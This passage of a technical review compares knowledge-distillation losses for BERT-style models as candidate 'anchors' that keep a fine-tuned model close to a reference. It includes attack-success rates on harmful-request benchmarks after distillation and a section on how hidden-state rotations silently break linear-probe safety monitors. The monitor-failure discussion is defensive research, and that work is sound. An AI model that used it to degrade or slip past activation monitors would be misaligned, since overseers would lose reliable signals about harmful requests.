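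A poor start may not be the only cause, however. A student that skipped general distillation but kept all the losses in the task stage still averaged 72.5. Jiao and colleagues don't say how they initialised it. If its layers were also random, the internal losses could train a student that output matching could not, much as hints let Romero and colleagues train networks too deep for output matching.

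DistilBERT and TinyBERT seem to disagree about which kind of loss matters most, since output matching helped most in DistilBERT and internal matching helped most in TinyBERT. Their starting points explain much of the difference. DistilBERT started with layers copied from its teacher, so the losses only had to adjust them. TinyBERT's internal losses had to train its layers from scratch, so their measured effect includes gains that DistilBERT got from copying. An anchored model also starts with working layers, so TinyBERT's large figures for internal matching probably overstate what an anchor would gain from it.

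In TinyBERT, Jiao and colleagues also started task-specific distillation from the small model that they had pre-trained without a teacher. Without the altered copies of the data, it averaged 63.6, slightly less than after plain fine-tuning, and its CoLA score fell from 19.5 to 12.4. A student that had been through general distillation averaged 68.4. The researchers conjecture that the independently trained model's internal states were organised differently from BERT's, so forcing them to match disturbed what it had already learned. If so, the result suggests that it's safer to anchor a model to a copy of itself than to some other well-aligned model.

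### The text on which the models are compared

Jiao and colleagues also removed whole procedures. The average score fell from 75.6 to 72.5 without general distillation, to 68.5 without task-specific distillation and to 68.4 without the altered copies of the data. Most of the drop from skipping general distillation came from CoLA, where the score fell by 10 points. MNLI, with 393,000 training examples against CoLA's 8,500, fell by only 0.3 points. A large training set can apparently make up for skipping general distillation, but size can't be the only factor, because MRPC has even fewer examples than CoLA and fell by just 1.7 points.

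The drop to 68.5 is the most relevant to anchoring. That student had already matched the teacher's internal layers on billions of words of general text, yet matching them again on the task's own sentences added 7.1 points. Agreement on Wikipedia was evidently not enough to reproduce the teacher's performance on other text. But the teacher also changed between the stages, from plain BERT to a version fine-tuned for the task, so the new text accounts for only some of the gain.

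Figures from the main ablation and the appendix are evidence against explaining the effect of the altered copies in the same way, as the benefit of comparing two models on more inputs. All four students below went through general distillation. The student in the upper right was apparently fine-tuned on the altered copies too, since it did so much better than the one beside it.

| Training on the task | Original examples | With altered copies |
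|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| Task-specific distillation | 68.4 | 75.6 |

The altered copies added 7.4 points without a teacher and 7.2 with one, so they helped as additional training data whether or not the student was matching another model. Xu and colleagues had warned that it was hard to judge TinyBERT because one can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the method and how much from the data.

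### Accuracy, agreement and refusals

Both ablations report only the compressed models' scores on language tasks. Neither Sanh and colleagues nor Jiao and colleagues measured whether the student kept the teacher's values or safety, and BERT had not been trained to refuse requests, so the student had no such training to inherit. The omission is still common. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models check whether abilities carry over, but not whether safety behaviour does.

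Even ordinary agreement with the teacher is different from accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured it as label loyalty, the percentage of MNLI examples on which student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. TinyBERT's six-layer version scored 82.7 percent accuracy on one MNLI test set, against DistilBERT's 82.4, and led by 1.3 points on the other. Yet both had a label loyalty of 88.9 percent, and their output probabilities were equally close to the teacher's. On this task, TinyBERT's layer-by-layer losses made the student more accurate without bringing its outputs closer to the teacher's.

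That is a warning for anchoring, which aims for faithfulness, but the test was indirect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the released models on MNLI without a teacher, so the internal losses no longer applied, whereas an anchor would still apply during fine-tuning.

The ranking of losses also depends on what researchers measure. Ahn and colleagues tested their DistilBERT variants for gender bias by checking whether sentences with male names or pronouns were closer to sentences about careers, mathematics or science than sentences with female names or pronouns were. The average score, where zero means no difference, was 0.992 with all three losses, 0.960 without the cosine loss and 0.670 without output matching. Output matching, the loss that raised accuracy most, therefore also raised average bias most, although two of the six tests in the average moved the other way. Bias also tended to be stronger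 in students with fewer layers, a cause that wouldn't affect a full-sized anchored model.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested output matching on refusals more directly in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small models that already had alignment training and trained them further on Dolly, the collection of harmless instructions. One version learned only from the example answers. Another gave equal weight to those answers and to matching the output probabilities of a larger aligned model from the same family. For two collections of harmful requests, the table shows the percentage on which an attack succeeded.

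| Student and test | Before training | Answers only | With output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

All three students became better at following instructions but less safe. Matching an aligned teacher's outputs on Dolly, which contains nothing the teacher would refuse, gave almost no protection. It lowered the attack success rate slightly in three of the six comparisons and raised it in the other three, including by 17 points for Llama on HarmBench.

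The format of the text mattered too. These students trained on instructions wrapped in the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers during training but restored them for the test, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19.2 percent instead of 51.4, and it improved less at following instructions. The teacher was a different and larger model, and the loss compared only outputs, so a hidden-state anchor to an earlier copy of the student might still do better. The experiment does give developers a reason to run the anchor on some harmful requests, formatted as users' messages will be, as well as on the new training data.

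## Why does MiniLM match relations between tokens instead of hidden states?

TinyBERT's student was narrower than BERT, so Jiao and colleagues had to train a projection to compare the two models' hidden states. *MINILM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) instead compares tables of how strongly each token in a text relates to every other token, which are the same size in both models. The student's vectors can be quite different from the teacher's, as long as they produce the same table.

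An anchored model is as wide as its reference, so it needs no projection. A relation loss would still give it more freedom than squared error does, by not penalizing some harmless changes, along with some harmful ones.

### Attention distributions and value relations

MiniLM trains the student with two losses, both of which compare the student's last layer with the teacher's last layer. The first is the KL divergence between their attention distributions:

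$$L_{AT} = \frac{1}{h\,l} \sum_{a=1}^{h} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(A^{T}_{a,i} \,\|\, A^{S}_{a,i}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the number of attention heads, $l$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $A_{a,i}$ is the attention distribution of token $i$ in head $a$. Unlike TinyBERT's loss on raw scores, this loss is unaffected by changes to the scores that leave the attention weights unchanged.

The second loss covers the value vectors that the attention weights combine. For each head, let $V_a$ be the matrix of value vectors, with one row per token and $d_k$ columns. The value relation is

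$$R_a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{V_a V_a^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The product $V_a V_a^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of value vectors, and the softmax applies to each row separately. The loss is again an average KL divergence:

$$L_{VR} = \frac{1}{h\,l} \sum_{a=1}^{h} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathrm{KL}\big(R^{T}_{a,i} \,\|\, R^{S}_{a,i}\big)$$

MiniLM's training loss is $L_{AT} + L_{VR}$. It has no term for output probabilities, hidden states or embeddings.

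Like TinyBERT's attention scores, value relations need no projection. Each of BERT's 12 heads uses value vectors of 64 numbers, while each head in a 12-head student half as wide uses vectors of 32. For a text of 10 tokens, the teacher's $V_a$ is 10-by-64 and the student's is 10-by-32, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But $V_a V_a^{\top}$ is 10-by-10 in both models, so the two can be compared directly.

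### A rotation that the loss ignores

Suppose a text has two tokens, with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each vector has moved by a squared distance of 2, but its dot product with itself is still 1 and the dot product of the two vectors is still 0, so the table of relations doesn't change.

If instead the first vector stays at (1, 0) and the second moves there too, the two tokens become indistinguishable to this head, and all four dot products are 1.

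| Change | Total squared distance | Value-relation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate both vectors by 90 degrees | 4 | 0 |
| Move the second vector onto the first | 2 | 0.059 |

Squared error is twice as large for the rotation as for the merger, even though the rotation preserves the difference between the tokens and the merger removes it. The relation loss penalises only the merger.

The same holds for any number of tokens. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then $Q Q^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so

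$$(V_a Q)(V_a Q)^{\top} = V_a Q Q^{\top} V_a^{\top} = V_a V_a^{\top}$$

Conversely, if two sets of vectors of the same width have the same dot products, one set is a rotation or mirror image of the other. The dot products therefore fix the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but not the directions they point in. Matching dot products seems sensible for a student that starts from random weights, since nothing would lead it to use the same directions as its teacher.

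### Better scores than TinyBERT and DistilBERT

Wang and colleagues trained a six-layer student on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the same text that DistilBERT used. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, and on seven GLUE tasks. The released DistilBERT and TinyBERT models in the table have the same number of layers, width and parameter count (66 million) as the student.

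| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | CoLA | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, the teacher | 76.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 81.5 |
| MiniLM | 76.4 | 84.0 | 49.2 | 80.4 |
| TinyBERT | 73.1 | 83.5 | 42.8 | 79.1 |
| DistilBERT | 70.7 | 79.0 | 43.6 | 75.2 |

MiniLM came within about half a point of its teacher on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI but scored almost 10 points lower on CoLA, the grammar task. Its lead over the other students is less certain than it looks in the table. The TinyBERT model had only gone through general distillation, without the second stage that added 7.1 points in Jiao and colleagues' ablation. DistilBERT's average also depends on which published GLUE scores are used, and the paper on MiniLM's successor lists the average as 77.6.

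A second experiment is fairer because Wang and colleagues trained all the students themselves, using the same data and settings. These students have six layers and hidden states of 384 numbers. SST-2 is the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

| Loss | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching only | 67.9 | 79.6 | 89.8 | 79.1 |
| TinyBERT's losses | 71.6 | 81.4 | 90.2 | 81.1 |
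| MiniLM | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 | 81.9 |
| MiniLM without value relations | 71.0 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 80.6 |
| MiniLM with squared error on values | 71.4 | 82.0 | 90.8 | 81.4 |

MiniLM beat output matching by 2.8 points on average, and by 3.7 points in an even smaller student with three layers. As with TinyBERT, some of this lead probably reflects the difficulty of training a new network from output probabilities alone. In *BitNet Distillation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested relation matching on a student that started from pre-trained weights. They converted Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern language model, to weights that take only the values −1, 0 and 1 (times a common scale). The student scored 86.7 percent on MNLI with neither loss, 87.3 with output matching, 87.7 with relation matching and 88.2 with both. Relation matching beat output matching by 0.35 points, compared with MiniLM's 2.6-point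 lead on MNLI. The comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways, but it fits the pattern from DistilBERT and TinyBERT, in which internal losses help a student less when it starts with working layers.

### Freedom to rotate doesn't explain the gain

Dropping the value relations lowered the 384-wide student's SQuAD 2.0 score by 1.4 points, and replacing them with squared error on the value vectors lowered it by 1.0. Freedom to rotate its values doesn't explain why the student did better with value relations, because the squared-error version allowed rotation too. The student's value vectors had fewer dimensions than the teacher's, so that version needed a learned projection, which can undo a rotation of the student's values and leave the error unchanged. The projection can also undo stretching, which the relation loss would penalise, so in this respect the squared-error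 version gave the student more freedom.

On the other two tasks, squared error was only 0.2 points behind value relations. Compared with matching attention alone, value relations raised the average over all three tasks by 1.3 points, and squared error on values raised it by 0.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the student some target for its values, rather than from the choice of loss. Developers using an anchor would be choosing between these losses for models of equal width, with no projection, and none of these runs tested that case.

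Wang and colleagues also tried matching relations between hidden states, which is closer to what most anchors compare. They report that the students' performance was unstable across different teachers, but give no figures or explanation. This is possibly because a few entries of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest and dominate every dot product. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran into this problem when comparing directions in the hidden states of current models. Without rescaling, the similarity between the same two models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. A relation anchor built on hidden states should probably rescale their entries first.

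### Three relations in MiniLMv2

MiniLM's losses pair the heads of the two models one to one, so the student must have as many as its teacher. This is awkward with a teacher such as BERT-large, which has 16 heads where the usual small student has 12. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *MINILMv2*, removed the restriction in two steps:

1. Join the query vectors of all heads into one long vector per token, and do the same for keys and values.
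2. Cut each long vector into any chosen number of equal pieces, called relation heads, and compute a table of dot products for each piece.

With 64 relation heads, BERT-large's 1,024 numbers are split into pieces of 16 and the student's 384 into pieces of 6. The two models then have the same number of tables, all the same size.

The student learns three kinds of table: query with query, key with key, and value with value. Each table goes through a softmax, and the loss is again the KL divergence. A 384-wide student trained on this combination averaged 82.2 on the three tasks above, compared with 81.9 for one trained on MiniLM's combination of attention distributions and value relations. Leaving out any one of the three relations lowered the score by 0.8 to 1.0 points. Adding the six remaining combinations, such as query with value, usually helped a little when the teacher was a BERT model,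 but took more computation.

A six-layer student as wide as BERT averaged 81.0 on the eight tasks, compared with 80.4 for MiniLM. When the student learned from an upper middle layer of BERT-large, it reached 81.7, slightly above the ordinary BERT's 81.5, and ran twice as fast as that model. It was still weaker on grammar, scoring 53.9 on CoLA against BERT's 58.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that CoLA needs fine linguistic knowledge that a model picks up from predicting words. Further training on word prediction raised the CoLA score but slightly lowered the others.

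Using more relation heads gives the vectors less freedom to rotate, because a rotation must stay within one piece to leave the tables unchanged. In a teacher of BERT's width, the values have 24,192 independent rotation angles when split into 12 pieces of 64 numbers, but only 5,760 when split into 48 pieces of 16. Going from 12 to 48 relation heads raised SQuAD 2.0 scores by 0.2 points with BERT as the teacher and by 0.7 with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. Scores rose slightly even though the vectors had less freedom to rotate, which is further evidence that this freedom is not why relation matching works.

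### Rotated values in an anchored model

Whether a rotation does any harm depends on what happens to the weights that use the rotated vectors. After a head has mixed the value vectors, an output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into that head's contribution to the hidden state. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, point out that a rotation of the values cancels if the output matrix rotates the opposite way:

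$$A_a (V_a Q)(Q^{\top} W_O) = A_a V_a W_O$$

The layer's output is then exactly the same as before, so squared error on the values would penalise this change for no reason. A relation loss wouldn't penalise it, and neither would an ordinary hidden-state anchor, because the hidden state after the layer hasn't changed.

If the values rotate but the output matrix stays the same, the signal that later layers receive can change even though the value-relation loss is still zero. In the two-token example, suppose the output matrix passes on the first entry of each value vector as a sign that the user is asking for something harmful. Before the rotation, the first token contributes 1 and the second 0. Afterwards they contribute 0 and −1, so a later layer that uses this signal gets the wrong input.

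If the later layers are also being trained, they can learn to use the new directions, but the training loss rewards this only when the signal affects predictions on the training text. A model training on arithmetic therefore gets no correction for misreading harmful requests. An output anchor on some harmful requests would supply that correction, and squared error on the hidden states would penalize the change in directions directly. If developers freeze the later layers, those layers can't adapt at all.

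MiniLMv2's query and key tables can also stay the same while attention changes. Rotating the queries and keys differently leaves both tables unchanged, but it can change the dot products between queries and keys, which attention depends on. Suppose two tokens have the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the same two vectors as keys, so that each token attends mostly to itself. If only the queries rotate by 90 degrees, the first token attends mostly to the second, but both tables are unchanged. This may not matter much for a student that will be fine-tuned anyway, but an anchor should also compare the attention distributions, as the original MiniLM does.

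The problem is slightly worse in current models, many of which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by angles that depend on the position. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), values in such models can still rotate freely if the output matrix compensates, but queries and keys can't. Even when queries and keys rotate together, only rotations within fixed pairs of entries leave attention unchanged. A table of relations between queries or between keys, taken before the position encoding, would therefore allow many rotations that change the model's behaviour.

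### Monitors that expect the old directions

Some developers monitor a model's hidden states with linear probes. A probe computes a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries, and a high total might indicate a harmful request. If training rotates the hidden states, later layers can adapt during training, but the probe keeps its old weights unless someone retrains it.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged after various updates. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, and in about 2 percent after quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely without training it further.

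The updated model usually still contained the information. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

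*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning moves directions in a model's hidden states by rotating them. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering the rest required a map that also stretched or mixed directions. A relation loss on the hidden states would have ignored the rotation but penalised the stretching and mixing. The estimate of half is uncertain because only one of the three pairs of models behind it consisted of the same model before and after more training. The other two paired models trained from different random starts. None of the models had an anchor, so the experiment shows how ordinary fine-tuning moves directions, not what a relation loss would have allowed.

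Probes can also keep working after a model's representations have shifted considerably. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one tuned for chat and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests also contain alarming words. A probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so much of a rotation may not affect it.

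The two results conflict less than they seem to. Duan also tested one probe on XSTest, and it was the most stable of the four, with large drops in 8 percent of cases across all updates, compared with 57 percent for the personal information probe. A probe whose ranking stays stable can also still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Tsatsos's original probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 38 to 68 percent after the move to the reasoning models. A developer who relies on a fixed probe would need to recheck both its ranking and its threshold after training with a relation anchor.

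### A relation anchor for images

Relation matching has already served as an anchor in computer vision. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the training of an image model with 7 billion parameters. Over a long run, the model kept getting better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at labelling their parts. Its developers added a penalty that compares it with an earlier checkpoint:

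$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

$X_S$ contains the model in training's unit-length vectors, one for each image patch, and $X_G$ contains the checkpoint's. Each matrix gives a table of dot products between its patch vectors, and the loss is the sum of squared differences between the two tables. The developers chose this loss so that the vectors themselves would be free to change.

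With a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the reference, the score on ADE20k, a test of labelling image parts, rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the checkpoint processed the images at higher resolution. Accuracy on whole images barely changed, from 88.2 to 88.0 percent. A checkpoint from step 1,000,000 made a poor reference because the damage had already happened by then. The penalty restored an ability while the model kept what it had learned since the checkpoint, which is encouraging for anchoring. But the comparison was with no anchor, so squared error on the patch vectors might have worked as well.

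*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this penalty's effects depended on the model's size and the choice of reference. It also identified a weakness that applies to text too. The table compares patches within one view of an image, so it doesn't directly keep the vectors consistent across views.

MiniLM's tables likewise compare tokens only within one text. Suppose every token of a harmful request has the value vector (1, 0) and every token of a harmless one has (0, 1). Every dot product within each text is 1. If training moves the harmless request's vectors to (1, 0) as well, neither table changes, but the values no longer distinguish the two requests. Unlike a rotation, this destroys information, so no realignment could repair a probe that read those values. If one table included tokens from several texts, the loss would penalise this change, but it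 still wouldn't penalise rotating all the texts' vectors together.

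## Does it matter which layers are matched?

MiniLM compares only the last layers of student and teacher, whereas TinyBERT matches every student layer to some teacher layer. Jiao, Chang and colleagues (2020) counted 9,375 possible mappings between a six-layer student and a 12-layer teacher in *Improving Task-Agnostic BERT Distillation with Layer Mapping Search*, even after requiring the pairs to stay in order and limiting each student layer to a range of teacher layers.

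An anchored model has the same layers as its reference, so each layer has an obvious counterpart. Some research on layer mappings is still useful for anchoring because it tests which layers are worth matching.

### The main mappings

The table shows which of a teacher's 12 layers each method assigns to a six-layer student.

| Mapping | Targets for student layers 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
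| Top | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Last layer only | 12 for student layer 6, none for the others |
| Patient distillation, "skip" | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, none |
| Patient distillation, "last" | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, none |
| ALP-KD | a weighted mixture of the teacher's layers for each matched layer |
| RAIL-KD | five random layers from 1 to 11, in order, then none |

The two patient mappings come from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Knowledge Distillation for BERT Model Compression*. They left out the student's last layer because output matching already trains it. They compared only the hidden state of a special first token, which BERT's classifier uses for its prediction, and divided each vector by its length before taking the squared distance. On six GLUE tasks, the skip and last mappings differed by at most 0.8 points.

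Passban, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *ALP-KD*, objected that any such mapping ignores some teacher layers and that the choice is arbitrary. They replaced the single target layer with a mixture of all $n$ teacher layers:

$$C_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_{jk} h_k^T, \qquad \alpha_{jk} = \frac{\exp(h_j^S \cdot h_k^T)}{\sum_m \exp(h_j^S \cdot h_m^T)}$$

Here $h_j^S$ is the student's hidden state at layer $j$, and the loss is the MSE between it and $C_j$. The teacher layers whose dot products with the student layer are largest get the most weight. With a four-layer student, the average over eight GLUE tasks was 77.0, compared with 76.4 for a fixed mapping and 76.0 for output matching alone.

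Passban and colleagues also trained two-layer students to match their first layer to a single teacher layer. The students averaged 66.1 with teacher layer 1, 65.9 with layer 6 and 66.3 with layer 12. Matching only the outputs gave 66.2, so neither the choice of layer nor the hidden-layer loss itself made a clear difference for these students.

*RAIL-KD* (Haidar, Anchuri and colleagues, 2021) drew a new random set of teacher layers for each pass through the data. The student was DistilBERT, which had already learned from BERT. It averaged 83.2 on the GLUE development sets when trained this way, compared with 82.7 with ALP-KD and 82.5 with the skip mapping. On the test sets the lead shrank to 0.2 or 0.3 points, depending on the version of the method. Random targets did at least as well as fixed ones, which is hard to explain if each student layer has to be matched to one particular teacher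 layer.

Haidar and colleagues also tested the students on data from other sources. For example, a student trained to classify the sentiment of short movie-review excerpts had to classify IMDb reviews. Across three such tests, output matching alone averaged 64.3, the skip mapping 62.9, ALP-KD 62.1, and the two versions of RAIL-KD 63.6 and 65.8. Adding a hidden-layer loss therefore didn't reliably help on unfamiliar text, even though it had helped on the original tasks.

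### Mappings that changed the score

TinyBERT's developers compared three mappings for their four-layer student, and the choice had a large effect on one task.

| Mapping | MNLI (matched) | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 82.8 | 85.8 | 50.8 |
| Top | 81.7 | 83.6 | 35.9 |
| Bottom | 80.6 | 84.6 | 38.5 |

The top and bottom mappings lowered the CoLA score by 12 to 15 points, but the other scores by only about 1 to 2.

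MiniLM found that matching only the last layer worked better than matching evenly spaced layers. Six-layer students averaged 81.9 with the last layer alone and 81.3 with evenly spaced layers, while three-layer students averaged 78.1 and 77.0, respectively. But the best single teacher layer depends on the teacher. MiniLMv2 found that the last layer was best for 12-layer teachers, but layer 21 of 24 was best for BERT-large and layer 19 of 24 for RoBERTa-large.

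Jiao and colleagues searched for a good mapping automatically. They started with a set of random mappings, trained a student with each one on a tenth of the usual text, and scored each student on three tasks. Mappings with higher scores were more likely to survive into the next round, where the program recombined and altered them at random. After five rounds, they trained a student on all the text with the best mapping. The last column below is the six-layer average recalculated without CoLA.

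| Mapping | Four layers | Six layers | Six layers, without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 72.1 | 77.2 | 84.3 |
| Last layer only | 73.4 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| Best found by search | 74.9 | 79.2 | 85.3 |

The best mapping for the six-layer student matched only its layers 2 and 6, pairing them with teacher layers 5 and 10. For the four-layer student, the best mapping paired layers 3 and 4 with the same two teacher layers. Jiao and colleagues conjecture that the teacher's top layers are too specialised in predicting hidden words to be useful for other tasks.

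The first round of the search gives a rough idea of how much the mapping matters. Twelve random mappings for the four-layer student averaged between 78.9 and 81.4 over the three tasks, and 20 for the six-layer student averaged between 83.1 and 84.7. Some of this spread is probably due to chance.

### Layers matched in reverse order

Yu and colleagues tested mappings that ought to fail. They trained three-layer students, as described earlier, with output matching and one of five treatments of the hidden layers:

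- no matching;
- forward matching, with evenly spaced teacher layers in the usual order;
- reverse matching, which pairs the student's lowest layer with the highest of those teacher layers;
- all-to-one matching, which pairs every student layer with the teacher's middle layer;
- random matching, which shuffles the forward mapping once before training, with results averaged over five runs.

Four of the tasks were from GLUE, and the table gives accuracy for these. The other two were DART, in which a model turns structured data into sentences, and English-to-Romanian translation. Both are scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. The students for these two tasks had three layers for reading the input and three for writing the output.

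| Initial weights and matching | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | DART | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, none | 63.2 | 81.5 | 61.2 | 81.1 | 38.8 | 8.0 |
| Random, forward | 72.5 | 83.9 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 32.6 | 18.1 |
| Random, reverse | 69.3 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 83.3 | 33.1 | 17.2 |
| Random, all-to-one | 74.0 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 85.4 | 33.9 | 17.2 |
| Random, random order | 71.2 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 82.9 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
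| Copied, none | 77.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Copied, forward | 79.7 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| Copied, reverse | 79.2 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 48.5 | 21.6 |
| Copied, all-to-one | 79.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Copied, random order | 79.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 48.2 | 22.0 |

Reverse matching did nearly as well as forward matching on most tasks, and slightly better on some. On MNLI with random initial weights, any mapping raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Copying weights from the teacher raised it by 14 points without matching, and matching then added only about 2 more. Copying also reduced the differences between mappings from 4.7 points to 0.5.

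Matching sometimes lowered the student's score. On DART, it helped when the student started with copied weights, but with random weights every mapping lowered the score by 5 to 6 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that matching made the student overfit in that case. In translation, by contrast, matching more than doubled the score of the randomly initialised student, but with copied weights three of the four mappings did slightly worse than no matching.

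An anchored model is a full copy, so deeper students resemble it more closely. All the students below started with copied weights, and their teacher scored 84.5 on MNLI.

| Student layers | No matching | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| 6 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| 9 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

In the nine-layer student, the gain from forward matching disappeared, and reverse matching lowered the score by a point. Translation showed the same pattern, with scores of 25.9 without matching, 25.7 with forward matching and 25.1 with reverse matching. DART was again an exception, with forward matching still raising the nine-layer student's score by 1.6 points.

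The nine-layer student did almost as well as its teacher on MNLI without hidden-layer matching, so it had little left to gain. The figures also don't measure how well a hidden-state loss resists drift. Output matching and hidden-layer matching both pulled these students towards the teacher, whereas an anchor has to work against a training loss that pulls the model away from the reference.

### Why reverse matching can work

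Yu and colleagues explain their result by the angle between two teacher layers as seen from the student. Let $s$ be the student's hidden state and $t_a$ and $t_b$ the hidden states of two teacher layers. The cosine of the angle is

$$\cos \phi = \frac{(t_a - s) \cdot (t_b - s)}{\|t_a - s\| \, \|t_b - s\|}$$

In measurements on MNLI and on translation, the angle between the directions from a student layer to two different teacher layers was mostly acute. When the angle is acute, a small step towards one teacher layer also brings the student closer to the other. Matching the "wrong" layer therefore still pulls the student in roughly the right direction.

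Suppose the student is at (0, 0) and the two teacher layers are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine between the directions from the student to the two layers is 0.98, and moving the student halfway to the first layer reduces its distance to the second from 10.0 to 5.2. But if the student is already at (10, 0), the two layers lie in opposite directions, so moving towards one increases its distance from the other.

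This explanation makes sense for a student that is far from its teacher. A transformer layer only adds a correction to its input, so a teacher's layers may well be closer to each other than to an untrained student's layers. The explanation also fits the damage from reverse matching in the nine-layer student, although a random order did no harm there on MNLI (84.4). Yu and colleagues didn't test it by changing the angles and checking whether the mapping then mattered more.

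The explanation does not apply to an anchored model. Each layer already matches its own target at the start, so pulling it towards any other layer would change a computation that was already correct. Mixtures such as ALP-KD's have the same problem, because each layer's target would include other layers' hidden states and the loss would not start at zero.

### Small tasks and poor starts

The studies that found large effects relied partly on CoLA, which is unusually sensitive. Its training set is small, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100, on which guessing earns zero, so small changes in accuracy can look large. Without CoLA, the average gap between TinyBERT's best and worst mappings is 1.7 points. In the search by Jiao and colleagues, leaving CoLA out of the average halves the six-layer student's gain, from 2.0 points (77.2 to 79.2) to 1.0. Yu and colleagues did not test on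 CoLA, so they could not have found an effect on it.

How much the choice of layers affects CoLA scores also seems to depend on how the student is initialized. Passban and colleagues initialized their smallest student with the teacher's first two layers, and its CoLA score stayed between 22.5 and 23.1 whichever teacher layer it matched. Haidar and colleagues' DistilBERT students scored between 50.2 and 51.3 on the CoLA test set with every mapping they tried. TinyBERT's student, whose CoLA score varied by 15 points, was too narrow to be initialized with any of BERT's layers.

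One result doesn't fit this pattern, because a better start did not make the mapping matter less. In *Extract then Distill*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) cut BERT's weight matrices down to fit a student half as wide and used the pieces as its initial weights. Matching only the last layer then gave an average of 81.7, and evenly spaced matching gave 80.6. With random initial weights, the averages were 80.8 and 80.0. A student built from such pieces is probably still far from its teacher, since the extracted weights raised the average by less than a point, while copying whole layers gained 14 points in Yu and colleagues' MNLI test.

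The mapping seems to matter most when a student learns its layers from scratch, where it usually changes scores by one or two points on tasks other than CoLA. Yu and colleagues' claim that the mapping doesn't matter much is therefore reasonable for students with copied layers, but too strong for small students with random weights.

### Middle layers in a model that sees images

*CompoDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines which part of a multimodal model to match separately from how to pair the layers. The researchers trained a student with a 1.8-billion-parameter language model to copy a teacher with a 4-billion-parameter one, both of which answer questions about images. They matched the tokens' attention to parts of the image, rather than hidden states, and varied which layers the loss covered. They measured general question answering and compositional reasoning, which here means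 understanding objects' attributes and relations.

| Layers matched | Question answering | Compositional reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| First 30 percent | 61.2 | 63.7 |
| Middle 40 percent | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Last 30 percent | 61.7 | 64.6 |
| All | 62.4 | 66.6 |

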